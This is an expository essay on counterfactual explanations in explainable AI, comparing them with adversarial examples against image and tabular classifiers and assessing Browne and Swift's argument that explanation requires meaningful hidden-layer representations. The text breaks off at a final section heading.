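# Interpreting hidden-layer representations in deep networks as a basis for counterfactual explanation

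## Hidden layers, counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "cat", through a long series of simple calculations. Training sets the numbers that govern these calculations, but those numbers do not by themselves show why a particular input produced a particular output. One popular form of explanation in explainable AI is the counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to differ for the system to reach another decision. Counterfactual explanations work well when the inputs are quantities that people already talk about, such as income or age. Many deep networks instead take in pixels, single letters or sound samples. Explaining their decisions this way depends largely on whether the intermediate results of the calculation, in the network's hidden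 layers, represent anything that an explanation could mention.

### From pixels to a class score

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) trained one on handwritten digits, and it is small enough to follow from end to end. Its input is a grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels, for example of a six. The network receives the image as 784 numbers, called input variables, each giving the brightness of one pixel on a scale from 0 to 1.

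The first stage consists of 100 units. A unit multiplies each of the 784 brightness values by a weight of its own, adds up the products together with a constant, and squeezes the sum into the range between 0 and 1. The result is the unit's activation for this image. Together the 100 activations form a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as a point in a space of 100 dimensions. A second stage of 100 units treats those 100 numbers in the same way, with other weights, and yields another vector. The last stage combines that vector into ten scores, one per digit, and rescales them so that they add up to one. If the score for "six" is the largest, the network outputs "six". With x for the image, W for the weights, b for the constants and σ for the squeezing function, the whole chain is

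h₁ = σ(W₁x + b₁)
h₂ = σ(W₂h₁ + b₂)
y = softmax(W₃h₂ + b₃)

where softmax is the name of the rescaling step.

A hidden layer is any stage between the input and the output, so this network has two, with activation vectors h₁ and h₂. These vectors are hidden only from the people who supply the image or read the label, and anyone who has the program can print them.

Training starts from arbitrary values and gradually adjusts the network's 89,610 weights and constants until the outputs match the labels on a collection of example images. The finished network misclassified 1.64% of new images. Each input variable has a predefined meaning, the brightness of a spot, and so does each of the ten scores. No one specified what the 200 units in h₁ and h₂ should respond to, so their roles are whatever resulted from training.

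Networks for photographs follow the same plan at a larger scale. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes AlexNet, a network with 650,000 units and 60 million weights that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Five of its layers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, and three are fully connected, like those in the digit network.

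### Decision boundaries and the data manifold

A classifier with only two input variables can be drawn on paper. *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) uses the example of an imaginary lender who considers an applicant's salary and number of pets. With pets on the horizontal axis and salary on the vertical axis, every possible applicant is a point. The classifier divides the plot into an area of approval and an area of rejection, separated by the decision boundary. An applicant with one pet and a salary of €28,000 is just below the boundary. She would be approved if she earned €1,000 more a year or had two more pets.

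Real applicants occupy only part of the sheet, called the data manifold, since nobody owns minus three pets or five million. The classifier still assigns a class to every point on the sheet, however far it lies from the training examples. In Freiesleben's hypothetical example, the model approves someone with 22 pets and an income of €10,000, although that many animals would probably cost more than the person could afford.

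For the digit network, the input space has 784 dimensions instead of two, and the boundary between fives and sixes is a surface in that space. Most points in it are images that look like static, and handwritten digits occupy only a thin region. Similarly, the network maps every image to a point in the 100-dimensional space of h₁, but real images reach only part of that space.

### Two kinds of altered input

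Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, asked what an organisation could usefully tell people about automated decisions that affect them, with the European Union's data protection law in mind. In their example, a bank tells an applicant that it refused her a loan because her annual income was £30,000, and that it would have offered her the loan if her income had been £45,000. Such an explanation gives the current values of some variables and other values at which the model would have returned a different score, with everything else constant. Ideally the change is as small as possible, leading to what Wachter and colleagues call the "closest possible world", a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactuals. On the sheet with salaries and pets, this change is the shortest step from the applicant's point to the far side of the decision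 boundary.

The shortest step depends on how one weighs €1,000 against a pet, and several steps may be worth knowing about. A counterfactual about something an applicant cannot change is of little use to her, so Wachter and colleagues recommend offering more than one.

A counterfactual explanation describes the model and leaves open whether the model is sensible. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. The trust would lapse if the person had a different star sign, and this explains the belief whether or not astrology has any merit. A counterfactual also does not guarantee the outcome it describes. Freiesleben points out that by the time the applicant has raised her salary, she will be older and the bank may have switched to another algorithm.

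An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that the model gets it wrong, usually in a way that people do not notice. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term. They took photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and searched for very small changes to the pixel values that would make it assign a wrong label they had chosen. The altered photographs looked the same as the originals, but AlexNet labelled all the ones shown in the paper "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 images was about 0.0065, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

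The small digit network was just as fragile. It classified all its training images correctly, but alterations with an average size of 0.058 reduced that accuracy to zero. Random noise of size 0.1, though larger, caused no errors. The errors therefore depend on the precise pattern of the change. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) call such changes "intentionally worst-case" and add that the network typically gives its wrong answer with high confidence.

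According to Freiesleben, the main difference between adversarial examples and counterfactuals is that only adversarial examples have to be misclassified. A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after the alteration, so the label "ostrich" is wrong. An applicant with £45,000 is a different case from an applicant with £30,000, and approval may be the right decision for her. Adversarial examples are not limited to images. In Freiesleben's lending story, an applicant who falsely reports two extra pets to get the loan has produced one.

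Searching for the nearest input with a different output can produce both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples. In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift (2020) attribute the difference between them to what the altered variables mean.

### Semantics

Browne and Swift take the word "semantics" from semiotics, the study of signs, where it refers to the relation between a sign and what it stands for. Semioticians call the relations among signs "syntactics". In the digit network, for example, the weights between h₁ and h₂ determine how strongly each activation in h₁ raises or lowers each activation in h₂, but a person could know all 10,000 of those weights without knowing whether any unit has to do with the closed loop of a six.

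Browne and Swift treat the relation between activations and words as a correlation that comes in degrees. Whether a unit means "whiskers" depends on how reliably its activation correlates with what English speakers call whiskers. They do not ask for a sharp definition of each activation, and they cite Wittgenstein, who held that many everyday concepts have "blurred edges" and that people still use them productively.

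The machine-learning literature uses "semantic" more loosely, and some authors apply it to any internal representation, whether or not it corresponds to something a person would recognise. Early papers on deep learning also tended to assume that such a correspondence exists, so that a network which recognises cats must have formed representations of whiskers and paws. Browne and Swift objected in 2020 that nobody had reliably shown this. Szegedy and colleagues located the "semantic information" in the whole space of activations rather than in single units, because the images that most strongly activate a random combination of units look alike to a viewer, just as those for a single unit do. This resemblance does not establish what the unit stands for. Only the stricter sense of "semantic", which requires a correspondence to something recognisable, is useful for explanation, because nobody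 can explain a decision in terms of a representation they cannot name.

### Satisfying and faithful explanations

What people want from an explanation is partly an empirical question. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) draws four findings from a survey of more than 250 publications in philosophy, psychology and cognitive science.

Explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they don't state the alternative. Miller imagines a user asking an arthropod classifier why it labelled a picture "spider" instead of "beetle". The answer is that the animal has eight legs and beetles have six. *Explainable AI* (2017) credits the philosopher Peter Lipton with the point that contrast makes explaining easier, because a complete answer requires knowing only how the two cases differ, not every cause of the event.

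Second, explanations are selective. The answer about legs leaves out that spiders and beetles also differ in their eyes and wings. According to Miller, people rarely expect the full cause of an event and are good at picking one or two causes from many, though cognitive biases influence the choice. Third, explanations are social. They are part of a conversation, and a good explainer fits them to what the other person already knows. Finally, people want causes, so a statistical generalisation does not satisfy them unless it comes with a causal explanation of the generalisation itself.

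The loan sentence does well by these standards, as Browne and Swift observe. It contrasts a refusal with an offer, mentions one variable out of many, and uses a word any applicant understands. It also names a factor the decision depended on.

None of this guarantees that an explanation is true of the system. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other. If engineers attach a text generator to a classifier and train it on explanations written by people, it will produce convincing reasons, but nothing in the training makes those reasons match the classifier's calculation. Conversely, a printout of all 89,610 numbers in the digit network, with the arithmetic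 for one image, would be entirely faithful, but almost nobody would find it a convincing explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg think an explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation that she mistakes for the model's actual reasoning.

Whether people like an explanation or find it helpful does not show whether it is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answers. A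 better test is to remove the words marked as important and see whether the model's output changes.

In practice, more plausible explanations may still tend to be more faithful. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) reports a positive correlation between plausibility and faithfulness on two language datasets, with GPT-4o judging plausibility, though the sample was small. Jacovi and Goldberg also urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation shorter than the model loses information. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts that view and requires that any check on an explanation be able to refute it.

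By this measure, the loan sentence is faithful within narrow limits. The bank can confirm it by entering £45,000 and checking the result. But the sentence does not describe most of the model, and Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that omits race is not evidence that race played no part in the decision.

The spider example is harder because a network that takes in pixels has no input variable for legs. "It has eight legs" is a satisfying answer, but if the network represents legs at all, it must do so in the activations of its hidden layers, and the answer is faithful only if the label "spider" depends on those activations. Can hidden layers supply the terms people use to explain a deep network's decisions?

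## How one calculation yields both explanations and adversarial examples

The search that can produce both counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples is an optimisation problem, which Browne and Swift write as

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′

Here x is the original input, such as a loan applicant's details or a photograph's pixel values, and x′ is the altered input. The function f is the trained classifier, whose weights stay fixed. The target y′ is an output other than the current one, such as "loan approved" or "ostrich", and d measures how far x′ is from x. The solution is the nearest input that the classifier assigns to y′.

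*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) treats a problem of this kind as the classic definition of a counterfactual explanation and describes most methods for solving it as heuristics. These methods find an input with the desired output but don't guarantee that it is the nearest one.

### The penalty form

The condition f(x′) = y′ is awkward to handle directly, because the inputs that satisfy it form a complicated region when f is a deep network. Wachter and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty:

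minimise λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

In this version, f returns a score and y′ is a target score. The first term grows as the score gets further from the target, and the second grows as x′ gets further from x. λ sets the weight of the first term relative to the second. Wachter and colleagues solve the problem for one value of λ, then keep raising λ and solving again until the score is close enough to the target.

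They do this with an ordinary training algorithm, but adjust the input instead of the weights. The search can get stuck at a point that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall, so they start it from several random points and keep the best result. The other results can serve as additional counterfactuals. Freiesleben uses one penalty formula of this type for both counterfactuals and adversarial examples.

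### Measures of distance

The result depends heavily on d. Three measures are common:

- The Euclidean or L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.
- The Manhattan or L1 distance is the sum of the sizes of the changes.
- The max norm is the size of the largest single change.

Szegedy and colleagues used the Euclidean distance for the first adversarial examples. Wachter and colleagues recommend an L1 distance that divides the change in each variable by that variable's median absolute deviation (MAD):

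d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

The MAD of income is the median gap between each person's income and the median income. If half of all applicants earn within £8,000 of the median, the MAD is £8,000, and a change of £8,000 counts as one unit. Variables that differ a lot between people can therefore change a lot and still count as a small change. A few extremely rich applicants would barely affect the MAD but could greatly increase the standard deviation.

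An L1 distance also tends to change only a few variables. Suppose two variables affect the score equally and the changes in them must add up to 2. Changing one of them by 2 gives a squared Euclidean distance of 4, but changing both by 1 gives only 2, so minimizing this distance spreads the change. The L1 distance is 2 either way. If one variable has even a slightly stronger effect per unit of distance, minimizing L1 puts the whole change on that variable. *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) likewise recommends L2 for small changes across all dimensions and L1 for changing as few variables as possible.

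Wachter and colleagues compared distance measures on a small network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade-point average and law school entrance test score. For each student, they asked what would have to differ for the network to predict an average grade. The answers below are for one white student with an above-average prediction, with race restricted to its two valid codes.

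| Distance | Grade-point average | Entrance test |
|---|---|---|
| Original values | 3.7 | 48.0 |
| Squared L2, unscaled | −1.6 | 45.9 |
| Squared L2, scaled by each variable's spread | 3.5 | 33.1 |
| L1, divided by MAD | 3.7 | 32.4 |

The unscaled distance counts one grade point the same as one test point, although test scores have a much wider range, so it produces an impossible grade average. The L1 result changes a single number and can be stated in one sentence. For two Black students, the L1 counterfactuals changed race as well as the test score, which showed that the network's predictions depended on race.

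### The linear case

For a linear score one can solve the problem by hand. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, did this in order to compare explanation methods with attacks, that is, methods for producing adversarial examples. Let the score be f(x) = w·x + b, where w·x is the weighted sum of the input variables. Let δ = x′ − x be the change and s the target score. With squared L2 distance, the problem is to minimise

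(f(x + δ) − s)² + λ‖δ‖²

where ‖δ‖² is the sum of the squared changes. In this version λ multiplies the distance instead of the miss, so it has to shrink for the score to reach the target.

Write g for the gap s − f(x). Since f(x + δ) = f(x) + w·δ, the first term equals (w·δ − g)². At the minimum the slope is zero in every direction:

2(w·δ − g)w + 2λδ = 0

It follows that δ is some multiple a of w. Substituting δ = aw gives a(‖w‖² + λ) = g, and therefore

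δ = (s − f(x)) w / (‖w‖² + λ)

Every variable changes in proportion to its weight. For any λ above zero the new score falls slightly short of the target, and as λ tends to 0 the change becomes (s − f(x)) w / ‖w‖², which closes the gap exactly. (In a 2021 preprint, Pawelczyk and colleagues gave a finite "optimal" λ that does not satisfy this formula. The published version uses the limit.)

If the classifier changes its answer where the score crosses zero, then s = 0 and the limit is −f(x) w / ‖w‖². DeepFool, an attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard published in 2016, uses the same step. A network's score is not linear, so DeepFool replaces w with the slope of the score at the current input, takes a step, recalculates the slope, and repeats until the label changes. Wachter and colleagues call the result of DeepFool "a counterfactual by a different name".

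### When explanation methods and attacks coincide

Pawelczyk and colleagues prove bounds on how far Wachter's counterfactual can lie from the outputs of two attacks, assuming the score is linear near x. For DeepFool, the distance between the two outputs is |s|/‖w‖ as λ goes to 0, where s is the counterfactual's target score. The outputs coincide at s = 0, where the model gives both classes a probability of one half. A bank that wanted a counterfactual to secure approval with some margin would choose a larger s, which would move the counterfactual further along the same line.

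The other attack, by Carlini and Wagner, minimises the distance plus c times a loss that is zero once the label has changed. For a linear score, its solution is δ = cw, so it moves the input in the same direction. It matches the counterfactual in the limit λ → 0 when c = g/‖w‖².

Methods that try to stay on the data manifold use a generative model, a network that turns a short list of numbers, called a code, into a realistic data point. C-CHVAE, a counterfactual method, and the "natural adversarial example" attack both look for the smallest change to the code that alters the classifier's output. They minimise the same quantity if they use the same generative model and no variable has to stay fixed. Their outputs can still differ because both methods search by random sampling.

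To see how close the methods are in practice, Pawelczyk and colleagues ran them on three data sets:

- Adult, with 48,842 people, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year
- COMPAS, with 10,000 defendants, where the task is to predict whether to release a defendant on bail
- German Credit, with 1,000 credit applications, where the task is to predict whether an applicant qualifies

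They trained two models on each, a logistic regression (a linear score converted to a probability) and a small neural network. For people with an unfavourable prediction, they computed the change each method proposed and ranked the variables by that change. The table shows the average rank correlation between pairs of methods, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones. The first figure in each cell is for logistic regression and the second is for the network.

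| Explanation method and attack | COMPAS | Adult | German Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter, Carlini–Wagner | 0.88 / 0.93 | 0.95 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.98 |
| Wachter, DeepFool | 0.91 / 0.97 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.97 |
| Wachter, natural adversarial examples | 0.57 / 0.71 | 0.83 / 0.74 | 0.44 / 0.71 |
| C-CHVAE, natural adversarial examples | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.90 / 0.98 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

Wachter's method produces results very similar to those of the two attacks that also follow the score's gradient, and much less similar to those of the attack that uses a generative model. The reverse is true of C-CHVAE, which also uses a generative model. In this comparison, the similarity between two methods' results therefore depends more on how they search than on whether they were designed to explain or to deceive.

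Pawelczyk and colleagues made two choices that favour agreement between counterfactuals and adversarial examples. They used L2 distance throughout, and they let every variable change, including ones such as age that an applicant cannot alter. With the L1 distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend, a counterfactual might change only income, whereas DeepFool's step changes every variable with a non-zero weight. All three data sets are tables of named quantities, so the results are not direct evidence about images. Browne and Swift disagree with Freiesleben about whether an identical calculation makes the two kinds of altered input the same thing.

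### A loan and an image

The same arithmetic can give a usable explanation in one case and an invisible change in another. Suppose a bank's model has a linear score and rejects an applicant who is 1.2 short of approval. Income has a weight of 0.8 per standard deviation, and one standard deviation is £10,000. Minimising the L1 distance, measured in standard deviations, puts the whole change on income because income has the largest weight in the model. The required rise is 1.2 / 0.8 = 1.5 standard deviations, or £15,000. If the applicant earns £30,000, the bank can say that £45,000 would have been enough.

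Next, take a linear classifier for colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, it has 150,528 input variables, each between 0 and 1. Suppose that every weight has size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and that the score is 6 short of the boundary with another class. This gap is five times the loan applicant's. The sum of the squared weights is 150,528 × 0.0001, or about 15.05, so the formula for the smallest L2 change gives each pixel value a change of size

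6 × 0.01 / 15.05 ≈ 0.004

An ordinary digital image stores each value as one of 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1, adjacent levels differ by 1/255, or about 0.0039. The label flips when every value moves by roughly one level, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative. Nobody would see the difference, and a reader would learn nothing about the picture from a list of 150,528 such changes.

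Each adjustment changes the score by only 0.00004, but there are 150,528 of them and they all push it in the same direction. If their signs were random, they would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.015, which is why random noise is so much less harmful than an adversarial change. The loan model has too few variables for the same effect. Even if the change were spread evenly over ten variables, each with a weight of 0.8, each would have to move by 0.15 standard deviations, or £1,500 for income.

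Switching to L1 does not help with this image. Because all the weights have the same size, the L1 distance is the same whether 150,528 values change invisibly or 600 values flip from one end of the scale to the other.

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this accumulation as the main cause of adversarial examples. If every input variable changes by at most ε, the score can change by ε times the average weight size times the number of variables. The number of variables has no limit, so with enough of them, changes too small for the image format to record can have a large effect. They tested a linear model, a logistic regression that told handwritten threes from sevens with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting each pixel by 0.25 in the worst direction raised the error rate to 99%. The shift is visible, but people can still read the digits easily. For GoogLeNet, a deep network that classifies photographs,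 a shift of 0.007 per value, which corresponds to one grey level on that network's scale, was enough to change an image's label.

### Accounts that go beyond linearity

Real networks are not linear, and the example cannot show how much of their fragility comes from accumulation. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that common designs behave nearly linearly because this makes them easier to train. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) objects that attacks work better when they recalculate the slope after each step than when they take a single step. Recalculating would make no difference if the score were linear.

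Freiesleben's survey covers other proposed causes of adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that these examples occupy improbable regions that neither training nor test data cover, while Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed that the decision boundary is tilted and runs close to the real data. Explanations that place adversarial examples off the data manifold cannot be complete, because Stutz and colleagues found some on the manifold in 2019. The same year, Ilyas and colleagues argued that networks rely on patterns in the data that are predictive but fragile.

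A more recent candidate for the cause of adversarial examples is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has dimensions by using overlapping directions. Because the directions overlap, a small change to the input can disturb several concepts at once. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, found that reducing superposition in toy models made them more robust, and that training them to be robust reduced superposition. In ResNet18, a standard image network, they tested only whether robust training reduces superposition, and found that it does. The evidence that superposition causes the fragility of full-size networks is therefore weaker.

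These accounts are partly compatible. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) accepts that linearity makes gradient-based attacks possible, but argues that the arrangement of overlapping directions (superposition) determines where a network is sensitive. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) argues that a network trained to resist attacks drops fragile patterns, so it has fewer things to represent and needs less superposition. In a synthetic data set where the researchers had chosen the fragile patterns in advance, the network dropped exactly those.

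## The argument that explanation needs meaningful variables

Accounts of why networks are fragile leave open why the same calculation gives a loan applicant a useful sentence but gives someone with a photograph 150,528 useless numbers. Browne and Swift call this contrast the explanatory divide. Their argument about its cause has seven steps:

1. Counterfactual explanations and adversarial examples are solutions to the same optimisation problem.
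2. Counterfactual explanations nevertheless help people understand a decision, while adversarial examples baffle them.
3. The choice of distance measure does not account for the divide.
4. Nor does the idea that adversarial examples fail to describe a possible world.
5. What remains is the meaning of the altered variables, so there can be no explanation without semantics.
6. Deep networks usually take in raw data, such as pixels or letters, with little semantic content.
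7. Anyone who wants to explain such a network must therefore find meanings in its hidden layers or "concede defeat".

To show what success would look like, Browne and Swift made up an explanation for an image classifier. The network labelled a picture "building" because hidden neuron 41435, which usually responds to hubcaps, had an activation of only 0.32. At 0.87, the label would have been "car". The explanation has the same form as the loan sentence, but its variable is inside the network, and someone first has to establish that the neuron responds to hubcaps.

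Browne and Swift call the example contrived, and in 2020 they were unsure whether anyone could produce a real one. They knew of promising cases, such as a unit that responded to many kinds of sports balls, but thought these were exceptions. Either researchers lacked the tools to find the meanings, or the meanings did not exist.

They also mention a third option, besides interpreting hidden layers or giving up on explanation. Engineers could give deep networks only variables that already have a meaning, as banks do. But this would lose what LeCun and colleagues called the "key advantage" of deep learning, that it works on raw data without people having to design the variables.

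### Sparse changes that are still adversarial

Browne and Swift argue by elimination, so their argument depends on how well they rule out the alternatives. The first alternative comes from Wachter and colleagues, who complained that attacks usually spread small changes over many variables instead of changing a few that a person could read. Browne and Swift agree that a short list of changes makes a better explanation, but they deny that this is enough, citing an attack that changes a single pixel.

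Su, Vargas and Sakurai (2017), in *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks*, describe each possible change with five numbers: the two coordinates of a pixel and its new red, green and blue values. Their program starts with 400 random candidates and combines them to make 400 new ones. A new candidate replaces its parent if it brings the classifier closer to a wrong answer. The program repeats this up to 100 times and uses only the probabilities that the classifier assigns to the labels.

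Su and colleagues tested the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes. In one version of the test set, changing a single pixel changed the label of 64% to 73% of the images, depending on the network. That version includes blurred and otherwise damaged images, and Su and colleagues also counted images that the networks had misclassified from the start. Browne and Swift's claim that one pixel suffices "in the majority of cases" is true only of that version. On the original test set, using only images that the networks classified correctly, the attack succeeded on 23% to 35%. With AlexNet and 150 larger photographs, it succeeded on 16%.

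The argument needs only some such cases. The altered pixel's colour values change by about half their range on average, so the change is easy to point out in a small image. The explanation "The network would have classified this image as a ship if this pixel had been yellow" is short and may be true of the model, but it does not help anyone understand the decision. Favouring a small L1 distance does not rule out the change either, because shifting three colour values by half their range gives a distance of about 1.5, whereas moving all 3,072 values by one level each gives about 12.

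Goodfellow and colleagues explain adversarial examples by the accumulation of small changes across many input dimensions. A one-pixel attack changes too few dimensions for much accumulation, and Su and colleagues conclude that accumulation may not be necessary to explain the fragility of networks.

A better measure of distance may still be possible, for example one that compares the objects in two pictures instead of their pixels. Freiesleben considers measuring distance in a late hidden layer and gives two reasons for scepticism. First, some units there respond to several unrelated things, so distances between their activations may not mean much. Second, an adversarial image looks almost identical to the original, so any measure that agrees with human judgement should rate the two as close, and the search would still find the adversarial image. He regards the question as empirical. But if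 a measure based on objects did work, it would do so by taking meaning into account, which would support Browne and Swift.

### Printed images and possible worlds

The second alternative is that adversarial images lie slightly outside the space of real images. Wachter and colleagues thought that a counterfactual should be close to the original and also come from a possible world. They added that counterfactuals could not reliably explain decisions about images until researchers could better describe what natural images have in common.

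Browne and Swift reply that people see manipulated images all the time, so an image is not impossible merely because someone crafted it. They also point out that adversarial images can still fool a classifier when printed and photographed.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tested this with Inception v3, an image classifier. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone under normal indoor lighting, and gave the cropped photographs to the classifier. They did nothing to preserve the adversarial changes. Each condition used about 100 randomly chosen images.

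They compared several attacks. The "fast" method changes every colour value in one step. The "basic iterative" and "least likely class" methods both take many small steps, and the second moves towards the label the network considers least probable. The table shows how often the network's first choice was correct. The limit is the largest change allowed to any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

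| Attack | Limit | Clean image, photographed | Adversarial image, digital | Adversarial image, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 72.9% | 28.4% | 49.0% |
| Least likely class | 16 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| Least likely class | 4 | 76.8% | 9.8% | 75.8% |

The fast attack was as effective on printed images as on digital ones, with almost two thirds of the images misclassified. But the network classified printed images from the least-likely-class attack with a limit of 4 about as well as clean ones. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods make subtler changes, which printing and photographing are more likely to destroy. This weakens the evidence for Browne and Swift, because the coarse changes survived best, while a counterfactual is supposed to be the nearest input with a different output.

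Later work partly fills this gap. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), printed examples of this kind seem to work only in limited settings, such as when the image is directly in front of the camera. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that printing destroys the effect of ordinary attacks. But when the attack used the network's predictions for photographs of the printouts, accuracy fell to zero in many cases, even when the changes were kept within limits that usually make them imperceptible. The experiment used only 113 photographs, taken by hand.

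Subtle adversarial images can therefore exist in print if someone designs them for it, which is enough if "possible" means physically possible. Wachter and colleagues seem to have meant instead that the input should resemble real data, and an image that nobody would encounter unless an attacker had planted it may fail this test. Browne and Swift concede that such specific noise is unlikely to arise by chance. Stutz and colleagues provide better evidence that adversarial examples can resemble real data, because they found some on the data manifold.

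### Whether meaning is necessary or sufficient

Even for tables of named quantities, an explanation needs realistic values as well as meaningful variables. In the law school example, the unscaled L2 distance produced impossible grades. It also changed one student's race to −0.4 before Wachter and colleagues restricted race to its two valid codes, 0 and 1. Grades and race are meaningful variables, but neither result would help a student understand the prediction.

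The case that meaningful variables are necessary for explanation is stronger. Comparing loans with photographs does not isolate the effect of meaning, though, because the two cases also differ in the number of variables and in how realistic the altered inputs are. A cleaner test is to imagine that the bank replaces the column names in its data with codes, so that "income" becomes "V7". The model and the nearest alternative stay the same, and only the meaning of the names is lost. But an applicant who learns that she would have received the loan if V7 had been higher knows nothing useful until someone tells her what V7 is.

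This supports the claim that the recipient has to understand what would have been different, but it does not show that every altered variable needs its own meaning. Freiesleben reproduces a pair of images in which a method for generating counterfactuals has turned a handwritten six into a five. A viewer can see that the line at the lower left makes the difference, although no single pixel in it means anything. Browne and Swift describe the factors that matter to people as "dispersed and discontinuous in pixel space", and conclude that neither sparse nor dense changes to pixels can reveal them. The pair of digits is evidence against this. Finding meanings in hidden layers is thus one way to explain a network that takes in raw data, but the argument does not show that it is the only one.

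### Freiesleben's reply

Browne and Swift rule out two alternatives, both from Wachter and colleagues, but there may be others. Another possibility is Freiesleben's requirement that an adversarial example be misclassified, which he thinks researchers have largely overlooked.

He asks the reader to imagine a perfect classifier, which gives the right label to every picture that has one. For a picture of a three, one can still look for the nearest input with a different label, and might find a nine that resembles the three. But no altered picture can fool this classifier, so it has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. The two therefore cannot be the same thing.

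Freiesleben sees a second, less important difference in how close the altered input has to be. In his definitions, which start from an input x and a classifier f,

- a counterfactual is an input c with f(c) ≠ f(x) for which the distance d(x, c) is as small as possible
- an adversarial is an input a with f(a) ≠ f(x) and d(x, a) < ε for which f(a) is also different from the true label of a

The attacker chooses ε, the greatest acceptable distance from the original input. Attackers often prefer an input some way beyond the decision boundary, because other models are more likely to misclassify it too. An explanation needs the closest input across the boundary, since anything further away may include changes that made no difference. Suppose a woman's loan application would succeed with a higher income, and the bank shows her an alternative application with that income and "male" instead of "female".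 She might conclude that her gender counted against her even if the model doesn't use it.

Freiesleben also uses misclassification to explain why the same search usually produces adversarial examples for images. Images from different classes tend to be far apart, so the nearest input with another label is likely to fall in a region without training data, where the classifier is unreliable. When the inputs are a few named variables, models are often more accurate on unfamiliar cases. The relations between the variables are also simpler, and changing one or two of them is less likely to produce an unrealistic combination.

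Freiesleben then gives counterexamples to the view that the meaning of the inputs separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Ballet and colleagues (2019) attacked models that use tables of named variables. They altered the variables that experts considered irrelevant to the decision, since nobody would pay attention to them. Conversely, Goyal and colleagues (2019) and Poyiadzi and colleagues (2020) produced what seem to be meaningful counterfactuals for images without using concepts from the network's hidden layers.

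The perfect classifier shows that adversarial examples and counterfactuals are different classes of input, but it does not refute the claim that one calculation can produce both. It also creates a difficulty for Browne and Swift. Its inputs are pixels, yet anyone could see the difference between the three and the nine. The invisible changes that fool ordinary networks therefore cannot be due only to the lack of meaning in pixels. They also arise because these networks draw boundaries between images that people would put in the same class.

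Misclassification does not explain the explanatory divide either, as a case that Freiesleben does not discuss shows. Suppose a network mistakes a dog for a cat, and an invisible change to the pixels makes it answer "dog". The new label is correct, so by his definition the altered image is not adversarial. Yet it explains the original mistake no better than the ostrich images explain anything. Whether the label is correct and whether people understand the change are separate matters:

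| New label | People understand the change | People do not understand the change |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | An income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 | An invisible change that corrects "cat" to "dog" |
| Wrong | Two invented pets on a loan application | An invisible change that turns "dog" into "ostrich" |

The invented pets fool the bank's model, but an engineer would also learn something important from them, which is that the model rewards people for owning pets. Freiesleben's criterion determines whether an altered input counts as an attack, but Browne and Swift still have the better answer to whether the input explains anything.

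His own definitions are compatible with this. He defines a counterfactual explanation as a presentation of a counterfactual that is "understandable to a human agent", and he agrees that the difference from adversarial examples is "semantic in nature". To define misclassification without knowing the true label, he suggests looking for changes to causally irrelevant variables that alter the prediction. For images, he thinks this may require variables such as objects instead of pixels. His criticism leaves in place the requirement that people understand the change, but it defeats the claims that the meaning of the input variables separates explanations from attacks and that a network fed on pixels can be explained only through its hidden layers.

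### The case for conceding defeat

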